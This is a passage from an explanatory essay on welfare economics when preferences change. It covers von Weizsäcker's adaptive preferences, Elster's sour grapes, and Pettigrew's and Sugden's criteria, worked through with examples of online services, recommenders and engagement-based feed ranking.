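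For the free service, the rule fails completely when nothing but the woman's tastes has changed. In the first year she could have used the service for 20 hours and chose 10. In the second she could have used it for 10 and chose 20. As long as she chooses what she prefers, her old tastes must favor the old amount and her new tastes the new amount. The same is true of anyone whose tastes change while their options stay the same. The rule can reach a verdict only if something else changes too:

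| What changes besides her tastes | By old tastes | By new tastes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −$50 | +$50 | None |
| Each hour gets $3 better | −$15.50 | +$114.50 | None |
| Each hour gets $5 better | +$12.50 | +$162.50 | Improvement |
| New advertisements cost her $2 an hour | −$68 | +$12 | None |
| New advertisements cost her $4 an hour | −$82 | −$22 | Harm |

Each hour has to improve by about $4.14 before the result is better by her old preferences, because the improvement has to make up for the ten or more extra hours she originally did not want. A company could therefore make an improvement worth $3 an hour by anyone's standard, and the whole change would still fail the rule.

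The rule can also yield a verdict if she does not choose what she prefers. If she regularly keeps using the service later than she wants to, the extra hours may leave her worse off even by her new preferences.

The standards also give different results in estimates for real markets. Tremblay and Tremblay report a 2001 study by Farr and colleagues that estimated the effects of lifting US restrictions on cigarette advertising. The estimates cover company profits, the health costs of smoking and the funding of television and radio, but their measure of consumer surplus leaves out harm to smokers' own health.

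| How the study values cigarettes | Change in total surplus |
|---|---|
| By tastes before the advertising | −$250 million |
| By tastes after the advertising | +$170 million |
| By old tastes before and new tastes after, as if people valued the image | +$4,970 million |

The first two rows have opposite signs, so the rule gives no answer. The third row, which corresponds to the $150 in the first example, is far larger than either. To get an answer, Tremblay and Tremblay treat advertising as 70% persuasive and 30% informative, which makes the total negative. But the 70% comes from surveys in which about that share of people said advertising persuades consumers to buy things they do not want. It measures how common that opinion is, not how much of cigarette advertising is persuasive. The result is also sensitive to the assumed mix. If 5% of the advertising created a valued image and the other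 95% was persuasive, the total would be slightly positive.

The rule's result can also depend on the starting point. Compared with having no service, 20 hours a month is worth $0 by the woman's old tastes and $200 by her new ones, so by either standard she is no worse off than if the service had never existed. But the two standards lead to different conclusions about whether she should have gone from 10 hours to 20.

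When tastes change gradually, an analyst who keeps updating the standard will miss most of the loss. Suppose the value the woman places on an hour rises by $1 a month for ten months, and each month the analyst judges the extra hour by her tastes a month earlier. The ten monthly losses of 50 cents add up to $5, but the whole change costs her $50 by the tastes she started with.

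## When improvements can be ranked although preferences change

The German economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker built a theory of welfare on updating the standard as preferences change, even though an analyst who does this can miss most of a loss. His *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013) compares changing preferences to a measuring rod whose length depends on the table it measures. The rod could still be useful to someone who knew how its length changed. He asks whether a person could get from one situation to another through a series of changes, each of which she prefers when she makes it.

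### Improving sequences

The theory starts from induced preferences, the preferences a person ends up with if she consumes the same things for long enough. In the simpler of its two models, the "class room model", this takes one period, such as a month, so her preferences this month depend only on what she consumed last month. An improving sequence is a series of baskets of goods in which she prefers each basket to the one before it, according to the preferences that the earlier basket induced.

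Here is an example adapted from one of his. A music service gives a listener J hours of jazz and S hours of soul a month. She judges any offer by a score, and lower scores are better:

score = a/J + b/S

More of either kind of music lowers the score, and the weights a and b measure how much she cares about each. If she craves novelty, a is the hours of soul she had last month and b is the hours of jazz, so she cares more about whichever she has had less of.

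| Change in hours (jazz, soul) | Weights (a, b) | Score if she refuses | Score if she accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) to (1, 3) | 1, 4 | 4.25 | 2.33 |
| (1, 3) to (3, 1) | 3, 1 | 3.33 | 2.00 |
| (3, 1) to (4, 1) | 1, 3 | 3.33 | 3.25 |

She accepts all three changes and ends up where she began. After the second change she has an hour less jazz than at the start and no more soul music, so a seller could stop there and keep that hour. If a series of improvements can leave someone with less of one good and no more of another, such a series is not evidence that she is better off.

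### Preferences that favour the familiar

Von Weizsäcker rules out such circles by assuming that preferences are adaptive. If a person prefers basket y to basket x under the preferences that x induces, she must also prefer y to x under the preferences that y induces. The same must hold if she finds y at least as good as x. For example, someone living in Berlin who would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris after moving there. Fixed preferences also meet this condition, as do those of a person who prefers whichever of the two cities she lives in. Adaptive preferences are a broader class than the sour-grapes preferences that Jon Elster described, in which people stop wanting what they cannot have.

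The listener's preferences become adaptive if we swap the weights, so that a is last month's hours of jazz and b is last month's hours of soul. She now cares most about what she is used to. Refusing a change always gives her a score of 2, because each number is divided by itself. The first change in the table would score 4/1 + 1/3 = 4.33, so she refuses it. If she had started at (1, 3), she would have refused the second change too, because it would score 1/3 + 3/1 = 3.33.

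No other series of changes could lead her in a circle either. She accepts a change from (J, S) to (J′, S′) only if:

J/J′ + S/S′ < 2

The average of two positive numbers is at least the square root of their product, so this condition holds only if J′ × S′ is greater than J × S. Every change she accepts therefore raises the product of her hours, so no series of accepted changes can bring it back to its starting value.

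Von Weizsäcker gives a similar argument for any number of goods. It assumes that satisfaction under different preferences can go on one scale, and that people get the most from a basket once their preferences have adapted to it. Write U(y; x) for the value of y by the preferences that x induces. For each step from x to y in an improving sequence:

U(x; x) < U(y; x) ≤ U(y; y)

The first inequality holds because she prefers the step when she takes it, and the second holds because getting used to y can only make her like it more. So each step raises the value of what she has, measured by her preferences once she is used to it.

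### The two theorems

Many economists would reject a common scale of satisfaction, and without one, adaptive preferences do not always prevent circles. Von Weizsäcker shows this with three options, which could be three apps of which a woman uses one at a time:

| App she is used to | Her ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| A | B, A, C |
| B | C, B, A |
| C | A, C, B |

A consumer switches from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A. Her preferences are adaptive, because she still approves of each switch after making it.

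His first theorem gives conditions under which adaptive preferences do rule out every circular improving sequence in the class room model:

- *Continuity.* If she prefers one basket to another, she still does after a small enough change in either basket or in her preferences.
- *Non-satiation.* She prefers a basket that has more of every good.
- *Regularity.* An indifference curve joins baskets that a person likes equally. With two goods, if two different sets of preferences give two different curves through the same basket, the curves meet only there. With more goods, von Weizsäcker also assumes that if she can improve from x to z by way of y, she can do so by way of some mixture of x and z.

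Von Weizsäcker proves the case of many goods by reducing it to two dimensions. He takes the basket farthest from the plane through the origin and the sequence's first and last baskets, and replaces it with a mixture of its two neighbours. The last condition ensures that each step is still an improvement. Repeating this brings the sequence closer and closer to the plane, and continuity lets him apply the two-good result there.

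The theorem does not apply to the three apps because there are no baskets between them. Von Weizsäcker (2005), in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, acknowledged that he could not simply extend his results to goods that come only in whole numbers. This limitation matters for services that people either join or leave.

The second theorem assumes that improving sequences never form circles. It also assumes continuity, non-satiation, and that a person with a fixed budget at fixed prices eventually settles on the same basket, whatever her initial preferences. Under these assumptions, there is a ranking V, independent of past consumption, such that V(y) is greater than V(x) exactly when an improving sequence leads from x to y. The assumptions also imply that her preferences are adaptive.

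To prove this, suppose that she eventually settles on y at prices at which she could also afford x. If she starts at x and receives that budget, her purchases will change with her tastes. At each moment she buys what she then likes best, and she could still afford everything she bought before, so she moves toward y through a series of improvements.

Next, suppose that her settled choices formed a circle: she chose y when she could afford x, z when she could afford y, and x when she could afford z. Joining the three sequences would make a circular improving sequence, which the theorem assumes is impossible. Finally, a standard result by Paul Samuelson and Hendrik Houthakker implies that choices without such circles fit a single fixed ranking.

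For the listener with adaptive preferences, V is J × S. It shows where she could get by steps she would accept, which may differ from what she would choose today. She would refuse a change from (4, 1) to (2, 5) because it scores 4/2 + 1/5 = 2.2. But she would accept a change to (3, 2), which scores 1.83, and from there she would accept (2, 5), which scores 1.9. Over these two steps, V rises from 4 to 6 to 10.

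Von Weizsäcker argued in 2005 that consumer surplus remains meaningful if economists calculate it from long-run demand, which is demand after tastes have adjusted to each price. Surveys that ask current users what they would accept to give up a service reflect their current tastes instead. Suppose the listener has four hours of each kind of music. To give up one hour of jazz at once, she would need two more hours of soul, since 4/3 + 4/6 = 2. By the long-run ranking, an extra hour and 20 minutes would be enough, since 3 × 5⅓ = 4 × 4. No amount of soul would persuade her to give up two hours of jazz at once, although by the long-run ranking four more hours would make up for it.

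If preferences are adaptive, current users will tend to demand more money to give up a service than the long-run ranking implies. This fits the finding that people want less money to stay off Facebook after a month away, though learning would also explain it.

### Are preferences adaptive?

If preferences are adaptive, consuming more of a good now raises demand for it later. Von Weizsäcker supports this with evidence on habit formation. People who eat meat for several days may then want fish, but he treats this as a taste for variety and recommends averaging over periods long enough to include the whole cycle. Similarly, a viewer who wants a different video each minute may still grow steadily more attached to the feed.

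Christoph Vanberg, in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, finds the link to habit plausible. He is less convinced by von Weizsäcker's claim that stable behaviour and institutions are indirect proof of adaptive preferences, because other theories could explain that stability. The evidence on AI is mixed. In the month-long chatbot trial by Kirk and colleagues, people came to like the colder versions more, as the hypothesis predicts, but the warmer versions less.

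### From a sequence to its end point

The theorems rank baskets by whether improving sequences connect them. To draw conclusions about welfare, von Weizsäcker adds an improvement axiom, which states that people whose preferences have adapted to their current basket prefer an improving sequence from it to keeping that basket, if they expect that no improving sequence will lead them back to it. They do not have to know how their tastes will change. He considers the axiom a weak assumption because people generally want improvements even when they know their wants will change as a result.

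Vanberg replies that the axiom is convincing when applied to someone learning to enjoy the piano but much less so when applied to someone taking up alcohol or tobacco. A smoker may prefer each increase in her smoking when she makes it, but before she started she might have refused the whole sequence if she had seen where it led.

His second objection is that the axiom compares sequences, while the conclusion compares baskets. Even if the listener would rather go from (4, 1) through (3, 2) to (2, 5) than stay at (4, 1), it does not follow that (2, 5) is better than (4, 1), and at the start she thinks it is worse. Von Weizsäcker must also assume that an analyst may call the end of a preferred sequence better than its beginning even when the person disagrees.

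This assumption could also justify coercion. If (2, 5) is better for the listener, she is wrong to refuse it, and a policymaker might impose it on her, as a parent might force a child to practise the piano. Von Weizsäcker says he values free choice for its own sake. Vanberg argues that, in that case, he can let people choose and does not need to rank the results, whether or not their preferences are adaptive.

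Von Weizsäcker's wider theory suggests a partial answer. He relies more on markets than on government to bring about such changes, because a company can launch a product that most people would have voted against but approve of once they have it. Customers can decline the product, so they are not coerced. But later approval is weak evidence of improvement when preferences are adaptive. If someone forced the listener from (4, 1) to (1, 3), V would fall from 4 to 3, yet once used to her new allowance, she would refuse to go straight back, since that would score 1/4 + 3/1 = 3.25.

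*Endogenous preferences* (*Constitutional Political Economy*, 2023) describes a later part of von Weizsäcker's answer, in which he accepts preferences influenced by other people as a measure of welfare, provided that the influences compete and no one has a monopoly. The article contrasts this with the economist Viktor Vanberg's view that voluntary and informed choices are what count.

The article argues that neither competition nor information is enough. It describes a study in which seriously ill patients chose between comfort care and treatment to extend their lives. Comfort care was chosen by 77% of patients when the form preselected it and by 43% when the form preselected life extension. The researchers then explained how the defaults worked and let patients change their minds, but only two of 132 did. More options can also overwhelm people, and the article argues that people need to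 be able to examine how they came to want what they do. That ability would make each step in a sequence better evidence of what the person wants, though it would not tell an analyst which basket is better.

### A seller who chooses the steps

A company that controls the order of the steps can benefit from adaptive preferences even though it cannot lead its customers in a circle. Suppose the music service pays royalties of $3 for each hour of jazz and $1 for each hour of soul. A listener's allowance of four hours of jazz and one of soul costs the service $13. In 11 small steps, each changing her hours by the same proportions, the service could move her to one hour of jazz and five of soul, which cost $8. She would accept every step. V rises from 4 to 5, so the ranking counts the change as an improvement. By her original preferences, the new allowance scores 4.2 and the old one scores 2.

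For the original $13, the service could have given her about 2.2 hours of jazz and 6.5 of soul, which would have raised V to about 14. The improvement axiom compares a sequence only with staying put, so it leaves out better offers the seller chose not to make. The theorem therefore supports the claim that she gained something by the long-run ranking, but not the claim that the seller served her well.

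Even this claim holds only if she accepts each step freely. If the service withdraws the old allowance before offering the new one, her use of the new one does not show that she prefers it. A step she takes because of a false belief, or at midnight against her own plans, may not be an improvement. A recommender that picks everything she hears has nearly the monopoly of influence that von Weizsäcker wanted to exclude.

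### Choosing an outlook

In von Weizsäcker's main model, tastes follow automatically from consumption. Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, instead model people who adopt the worldviews by which they judge their experiences. A trait called mindset flexibility determines how much weight a person gives to a worldview she might adopt, compared with the one she has now. With f for that weight, the basic calculation is:

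value of switching = f × value by new worldview + (1 − f) × value by current worldview

Suppose an ambitious amateur pianist values an evening of practice at 8 and an evening on her feed at 2. If she were more easygoing, she would value practice at 3 and the feed at 10. Becoming easygoing and spending her evenings on the feed is worth 10f + 2(1 − f), where f is her flexibility, the weight she gives her new preferences. This exceeds the 8 she gets from staying as she is only if f is above 0.75. If she is less flexible, she keeps practising. Someone who is already easygoing would not become ambitious at any value of f, because the switch would be worth at most 8 and she already has 10.

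In the online appendix, Bernheim and colleagues prove that people who expect to keep whatever worldview they choose cannot go round in circles among these worldviews. Each activity must look best from the worldview that goes with it, and that worldview must favour the activity. The pianist switches only if:

f × (10 − 8) ≥ (1 − f) × (8 − 2)

The right-hand side is her loss as judged by her current worldview, and it is positive because that worldview favours practice. The left-hand side must therefore be positive too, so the value of her life, judged by the worldview she holds at the time, rises with every switch. Because this value always rises, the switches cannot form a circle, as in von Weizsäcker's simpler argument. Like that argument, this one depends on comparing satisfaction across different preferences, which von Weizsäcker's theorems avoid.

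The appendix also covers people who foresee changes in their preferences. If one worldview makes every activity seem better, such a person may adopt it gradually and end up choosing an activity that she ranked lower under her original worldview.

An analyst who knew that the pianist had chosen her easygoing outlook, knowing what it involved, could conclude that the change was worthwhile by a standard that gave some weight to both outlooks. The analyst cannot infer that standard from her evenings on the feed, which look the same whether she is very flexible, her feed changed her outlook without her choosing it, or she still wants to practise but lacks self-control. Even a deliberate choice provides little information about her old ambitions if f is close to 1, because a very flexible person does best to adopt whichever outlook is easiest to satisfy.

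### A range instead of a ranking

*Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (2026) proposes an approach for cases where no single set of preferences can serve as the standard. One of its examples is Ljubljana, which announced plans in 2007 that included a car-free city centre. Many residents objected, but approval was high after the change. They may have learned that their fears were unfounded or come to prefer whatever they had.

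Some philosophers would resolve such conflicts by choosing the preference that best fits a person's other attitudes or deeper values. The article argues that this can work for small interventions, such as moving the cakes in a cafeteria, because the person's other attitudes stay the same, but a large intervention may change those too. The article therefore treats conflicting preferences as a range, much as Bernheim and Rangel do. It regards preferences as evidence of welfare rather than as what constitutes it, so other evidence can help choose a point within the range.

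Suppose an efficient appliance has equal chances of saving its owner €1,500 and costing her €1,000. If she counts losses double, it is worth −€250 to her, and if she counts gains and losses equally, it is worth €250. Her preferences do not determine whether a law requiring the appliance would benefit her, but a randomized trial of how owners fare might. Under the article's approach, a policymaker could not go outside the range set by these two ways of counting losses, even on good evidence, because that would impose a standard she does not hold in any setting.

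For the free online service described earlier, the ten extra hours a month would be worth between −$50 and $50, and evidence about the user's sleep or mood could help to locate the value within that range. The range widens as the service changes her tastes more. If they had shifted twice as far, she would have added 20 hours, worth −$200 by her old tastes and $200 by her new ones. Very little could then be ruled out from her preferences alone, and the conclusion would depend mostly on the other evidence.

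## Which preferences deserve weight

The woman's ten extra hours a month on the free service leave her $50 worse off by her old tastes and $50 better off by her new ones. An analyst who wants a narrower range needs a reason to trust one set of tastes over the other. Philosophers have looked for that reason in how a preference arose, whether it would survive more information or reflection, and when the person holds it. The economist Robert Sugden avoids the choice by assessing what people are free to do instead of whether they get what they want.

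### Sour grapes

In *Sour grapes*, Elster argued against judging a situation only by how far it satisfies people's wants. He used the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. By that standard, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, even though he stopped wanting them only because he could not have them. Elster concluded that an analyst has to know how a want arose before deciding how much its satisfaction counts.

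Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum have applied the idea to people living with poverty or discrimination. A woman whose family never let her study may not complain about it. Sen and Nussbaum would judge her situation by what she is able to do and be, not only by how content she is.

Elster distinguished sour grapes from several processes that can look the same from outside. Suppose a woman who loves concerts moves to a town that has none, and later says she would rather listen to recordings at home.

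| What happened | Process | How Elster would treat it |
|---|---|---|
| She listened closely to recordings for the first time and liked them better | Learning | Judge by the new preference |
| She missed concerts and deliberately taught herself to enjoy recordings | Character planning | Usually judge by the new preference |
| A record company set out to change what she wanted, and succeeded | Manipulation | Reject the new preference |
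| She persuaded herself that the orchestra had always played badly | Wishful thinking | Treat it as a mistaken belief, not a new taste |
| She lost interest in concerts, without meaning to, because she could not go | Sour grapes | Distrust the new preference |

Most worries about feeds do not involve sour grapes in this strict sense. Elster points out that a want cannot come from necessity if the person knows she is free to do otherwise, and the woman could have used the free service for ten hours or twenty in either year. The idea fits better when a service takes something away. If a feed stops showing posts by friends, and its users gradually stop caring about their friends' news, the users' contentment is weak evidence that they lost nothing.

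Elster tentatively proposed a test for such cases. When someone's options change, she may become indifferent between things she used to rank, or start to rank things that used to seem equal. But if she strictly preferred x to y, she should not come to strictly prefer y to x. The fox may lose interest in grapes, but that gives him no reason to start preferring strawberries to raspberries.

Learning can reverse a ranking too, so Elster also checks whether the change lasts once the old options return. A change caused by learning should last, unlike one caused by sour grapes. People who had spent a month off Facebook were still using the app less several weeks after they were free to return, which is evidence against sour grapes. It does not show that they learned something, because a broken habit could last just as long, and Elster accepts that some addictions are irreversible.

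Elster's main example is the Industrial Revolution. Suppose it made people richer but raised their hopes faster than their incomes, so they were less satisfied but still didn't want to go back. Elster imagines them saying, "We were happier before we got these fancy new things." Someone who adds up satisfaction would have to prefer the old society. Elster rejects this because people had begun to form wants of their own, and he thinks a large gain in autonomy can outweigh a small loss of satisfaction. He does not say how large the gain has to be. He also concedes a gap in the argument, since the frustration might have come from unrealistic expectations rather than new wants.

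### Accepting how a preference arose

Elster could list ways in which wants fail to be autonomous but admitted that he could not define an autonomous want. One alternative is to let the person decide which of her preferences count. If she has authority over her own life, and a hidden influence is objectionable because it bypasses that authority, then a preference should count if she still approves of it after learning how it arose. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2021) describes a version of this test by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein for nudges, which steer people's choices. A nudge passes if the person, after learning how it worked, is happy with both the influence and the decision.

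Pettigrew's counterexample is a man who is set against adopting a child. His government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to get him to adopt. He comes to love the child, and when he learns what the government did, he is glad. The manipulation passes the test because it also changed the preferences he uses to judge it.

Requiring people's approval before something shapes their preferences would rule out manipulation, but it would also rule out much of ordinary development. A girl whose parents make her practice the piano may object at the time and be grateful at thirty, partly because the lessons gave her the standards by which she now judges them. All preferences have causes, and few people would have approved in advance of everything that shaped theirs.

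A better version of the test is whether people accept the method of influence, whatever preferences result. A listener can accept a service that introduces her to unfamiliar music and reject one that looks for moments when she is too tired to stop, without deciding whether she ought to love jazz. This version allows for education and upbringing but still excludes some kinds of influence. Her views about methods could change too, but a service has less reason to alter those than her taste in music.

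Even with a reliable test of a preference's origin, analysts would still have to decide what should replace a preference that fails it. If the woman's new taste for the free service does not count, her old tastes are the obvious substitute, but radio, advertising and earlier feeds may have shaped those too.

### Information and experience

Another approach is to judge welfare by what a person would want if she were fully informed and thinking clearly, regardless of where her preferences came from. The rationale is that people can be wrong about their options, and full information and clear thinking would correct those mistakes.

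The difficulty is that the informed person may have different interests from the actual one. Thoma gives the example of someone who would no longer want to read and learn if she already had all publicly available information. Her informed preferences would then imply that books are worthless to her now. Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, adds that satisfying the preferences of a perfectly rational self might leave the actual person indifferent or even deeply upset.

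Thoma replies by correcting only a person's reasoning about how to get what she already cares about, as Bernheim does. That cannot settle which preferences should count when what she cares about changes. The woman with the free service could be fully informed in both years and still want ten hours in one and twenty in the other.

People who have tried both options may be better judges of them, but Elster argues that this depends on why their preferences changed. He discusses Sen's example of a farm worker who is reluctant to move to a city with higher wages but might prefer it after living there. If he would discover something about city life, his later preference deserves more weight. If he would simply come to prefer wherever he lived, the same reasoning would justify moving him back to the farm. Someone who alternated between the two every year would have more information, but Elster suspects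 that such a person would have less character.

An experiment that alternated months with and without a service could distinguish users who had learned something from users whose tastes followed their circumstances. Those who had learned something should settle on an opinion of the service, while the others would keep changing theirs.

### Reflection that someone else can steer

A person's considered values might also provide a standard. In *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics*, DesRoches describes Joe, who must choose between cake and fruit in a cafeteria. Joe is committed to his health, meaning that he cares about it, thinks he has good reasons to, and would still care about it on reflection. But he picks the cake when the owner displays it prominently. DesRoches treats the fruit as better for him, other things being equal, because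 a stable commitment is better evidence of his welfare than a choice that depends on the display.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman had earlier used Joe in a similar argument, and Infante and colleagues objected that Joe may also value spontaneity and small pleasures. He thinks about pleasure when he is in front of the cake and about his waistline when he is in front of a mirror, and the second judgment is not obviously more accurate. DesRoches can answer that a real commitment holds in both places, which is plausible for someone who has cared about his health for years. But many people have no settled view on how much jazz or scrolling belongs in a good life, and the answer doesn't cover them.

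Reflection also depends on what someone brings to mind, and an AI system can influence that. A user who asks a chatbot whether she spends too much time online may get considerations she would not have thought of, in an order she did not choose. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, people who asked Claude for verdicts on their personal lives seldom challenged its answers. Talking to other people does not always correct for this influence, because agreement after a discussion may reflect conformity. Elster notes that a dissenting minority tends to go along with the majority even when nobody applies pressure.

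Some philosophers would instead ask which preferences the person would prefer to have. This works when the answer stays the same. Pettigrew's character Giang values seriousness but wishes he valued it slightly less, and he expects that spending time with a less serious friend would have that effect. If he is still pleased with the change afterward, his old and new selves agree that it was good, even though they disagree about how to spend an evening. But often the preference about which preferences to have changes too. A man who prefers his life without children may also be glad to have that preference, and after adopting a child he may be just as glad to have lost it.

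### Experiences that nobody can preview

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that the information needed for some choices does not exist in advance. Friedman (2015), in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*, quotes her two definitions. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have learned without it, and personally transformative if it substantially changes her core preferences or how she experiences being herself. Becoming a parent may be both.

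If a woman cannot know what parenthood would be like for her, her present preference about it is not fully informed. Becoming a parent would give her that knowledge but might also change what she wants, so her later preference would not show what her earlier self would have wanted with the same knowledge. Neither preference can therefore be the neutral, informed standard. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, conclude that asking people to judge for themselves gives no unique answer in such cases, because people might be happy with either choice. Paul and Sunstein think direct criteria of welfare might settle the matter, though comparing such different lives raises serious problems.

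A woman deciding whether to have a child can estimate her future tastes from how similar people changed when they became parents, but Paul doubts that this is enough. Sebo and Paul (2021), in *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience*, say that experiences like becoming a parent limit our ability to make plans that are both authentic and informed. Someone who has a child because most parents report being glad is relying on other people's responses instead of her own understanding of what she would be choosing.

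Reports from similar people still help an analyst estimate what will happen to a user, but they cannot determine how much her earlier objections should count. The problem is also smaller for services that people can easily try and leave. A month of listening to jazz gives a fair idea of what another month would be like, but a teenager cannot try out an adulthood shaped by years of confiding in a chatbot.

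### Past and future desires

If no single set of preferences is authoritative, all of them might count. Parfit (1984) examined this idea in *Reasons and Persons*. Many philosophers think that a rational person should care about her whole life and give her future desires the same weight as her present ones. If the timing of a desire doesn't matter, her past desires should have the same weight too.

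Parfit imagines a man whose two strongest desires, for fifty years, are that Venice survives and that he helps to save it. He pays regularly into a fund. Then a new passion replaces his concern for Venice. If stronger and longer-lasting desires count for more, his fifty years of caring about Venice could outweigh everything he will want in the few years he has left, in which case he ought to keep paying even though he will never want to again.

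Few people would accept that. But if he can ignore a desire because it is past, it is hard to explain why he must give full weight to desires he does not have yet.

Parfit considers two reasons to ignore a past desire, other than the fact that it is past. The first is that some desires are conditional on their own persistence. Someone who plans to swim when the moon rises usually means to do so only if she still feels like it. The second is that the person may have rejected the values behind the desire. This reason also applies to future desires. In an example Parfit takes from Thomas Nagel, a young man values spontaneity and risk but expects to value security and status in twenty years. If he thinks those later values are worthless, he cannot be expected to treat them as equal to his present ones. But if he expects to become wiser and knows what he will then believe, he has in effect already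 changed his mind.

These distinctions help with the example of the free service. If the woman originally wanted ten hours a month only because that was how much she enjoyed, the wish no longer applied once her enjoyment changed. If she wanted not to become someone who spent twenty hours a month online, the wish was about her future self, and losing it does not show that it was mistaken. Researchers could ask people which kind of wish they have before they start using a service.

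Parfit's argument is less helpful for deciding which year's tastes should take priority. It gives special weight to a person's present values because it concerns what she has reason to do now. An analyst comparing two years is not deciding from the standpoint of either one, so neither year's tastes count as the present ones.

### A weighted average of selves

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats a person as a group whose members are her selves at different times. A committee that has to act together should take account of what each member values, and a person making a decision acts on behalf of all her selves in a similar way. She should therefore judge each option by a weighted average of how good it is for them:

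value of option = (past weight × past value) + (present weight × present value) + (future weight × future value)

The weights add up to 1. Pettigrew's example is Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She values independence, so police work is worth 2 to her past and present selves, while conservation is worth 6. If she joins the police, the job will change her values until it is worth 18 to her, but her values will stay the same if she chooses conservation.

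| Weight on her future self | Police | Conservation | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5.2 | 6 | Conservation |
| 0.25 | 6 | 6 | Tie |
| 0.33 (equal weights) | 7.3 | 6 | Police |

The free service happens to have the same threshold. Suppose the woman's enjoyment of everything else stays the same. Without the change in tastes, her ten hours are worth $50. With the change, her twenty hours are worth $0 by her old tastes and $200 by her new ones, so the change is worthwhile if her new tastes have a weight above one quarter (200 × 0.25 = 50).

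An analyst could instead average the two verdicts on the extra ten hours, −$50 and +$50. The average would favor the change only if the +$50 verdict got more than half the weight. Pettigrew's method gives a different result because it also counts the extra enjoyment the consumer gets from the first ten hours. Counting that enjoyment makes sense for someone choosing between two lives, if a dollar represents the same benefit under both sets of tastes. But the values have to cover her whole life. If the service seems better only because everything else has become duller, as in the earlier case where she ended up $250 worse off, no weighting would favor the change.

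Pettigrew acknowledges that equal weights have an unpleasant consequence. Aneri's numbers could also describe a choice between learning to approve of an oppressive society (2, 2 and 18) and working to make it less oppressive (6, 6 and 6). With equal weights, she should learn to approve. The same reasoning would let a company justify almost any product by making its users love it enough.

Pettigrew suggests that people may give less weight to selves whose values are far from their present ones, and none to selves with impermissible values. A self produced by a more extreme change then counts for less, even if it would be more satisfied. He would also give past selves some weight when their sacrifices made the present self's opportunities possible. Yet he finds few rational constraints on the weights, so people can use his formula and still disagree about nearly every difficult case. Discounting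 distant values also offers little protection against gradual change, because someone who resets the weights each month will always find next month's self close enough to deserve nearly full weight.

Pettigrew's theory also explains why it can be a mistake to rely on later approval. He imagines two meals, each of which begins with a pill that changes the diner's tastes. In numbers invented here:

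| Meal | Value of lemon sorbet | Value of chocolate ice cream | Dessert served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pill A | 8 | 9 | Lemon sorbet |
| Pill B | −9 | −8 | Chocolate ice cream |

After pill A she wishes she had the other dessert, and after pill B she is glad she doesn't have it. Pill A is still the better choice, because she enjoys what she gets. A survey that asks users whether they are glad to have a service compares having it with not having it, which is the kind of comparison that favors pill B. However, Pettigrew's comparison requires a common scale for different tastes, which many economists doubt is possible.

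### Opportunity instead of preference

Sugden would do without such comparisons. As Thoma explains, he thinks welfare economists should address citizens and show each of them that a policy is in her interests. She may not know what she will want in future. But if she keeps every option she has and gains another, she can still get whatever she would have chosen before. Sugden therefore counts the larger set of options as an improvement, without asking which preferences are the right ones:

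B is better than A if B contains every option in A and at least one more

When the free service first appeared, the woman kept her existing options and gained a new one, so she was better off even if the service later changed her tastes. Her options stayed the same between the first year and the second, so she neither gained nor lost. If the company then replaced the service with a version full of advertisements, she would lose one option and gain another. The criterion could not rank that change, although she would be worse off by both her original and her changed tastes if the advertisements cost her $4 an hour.

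People sometimes want fewer options. In the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues, most of those who had the limit tool used it to restrict themselves. The tool is an additional option, but using it removes options from the same person the next day. Pettigrew notes that whether this reduces her autonomy depends on whether autonomy belongs to the whole person or to each of her selves. An analyst applying Sugden's criterion faces the same difficulty in deciding whose opportunities to count.

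A recommender presents a further problem because it can change what people choose without removing any options. Pettigrew observes that people are more likely to choose an option at the top of a list. Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes an example that Sunstein put to Sugden. Mary's default health plan is the cheap one, Bronze, and she has no interest in switching. In a parallel world, the default is a more expensive plan, and she is just as content. Both worlds offer her the same plans, so the criterion ranks them equally, although the default decides which plan she has. Similarly, Netflix could move most of its titles far down its lists without reducing anyone's opportunities by this measure.

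One remedy is to include the effort of finding an option in its description. A lamp on the first page and the same lamp on the tenth page then count as different options, and moving the lamp to the tenth page removes the easier one. But almost any change to a recommender moves some items up and others down, which removes some easy options and adds others, so an analyst could not use the criterion to compare the old and new rankings. To call the new ranking better, the analyst would have to decide which options matter more to the user, and so would need her preferences again.

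The criterion is more useful for features that leave the original ranking in place, such as a search box or a button that switches to an unpersonalized feed. Such features increase what a user can easily reach, if she notices them.

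## Why engagement and approval are imperfect stand-ins for welfare

Companies that run feeds and chatbots have to choose what to train them on before philosophers agree on which preferences should count. They need a signal they can collect from millions of people, usually clicks, time spent or ratings of replies. Training makes a system better at raising these measures, which benefits users only to the extent that the measures track their welfare.

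### From a click to a claim about welfare

Most social media platforms earn their money from advertising, so they want people to keep coming back. As *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out, that goal is too general to determine which post a particular person should see next. Platforms typically rank posts by clicks, shares and likes instead, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. A model predicts how likely the user is to take each action, and the platform adds up the predictions:

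score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

In April 2023, Twitter (now X) used ten predictions of user behavior to score tweets, including the chance that a user would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports that X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that ratio, a post with a 2% chance of drawing a reply scores higher than one with a 50% chance of a like (0.02 × 27 = 0.54, versus 0.50).

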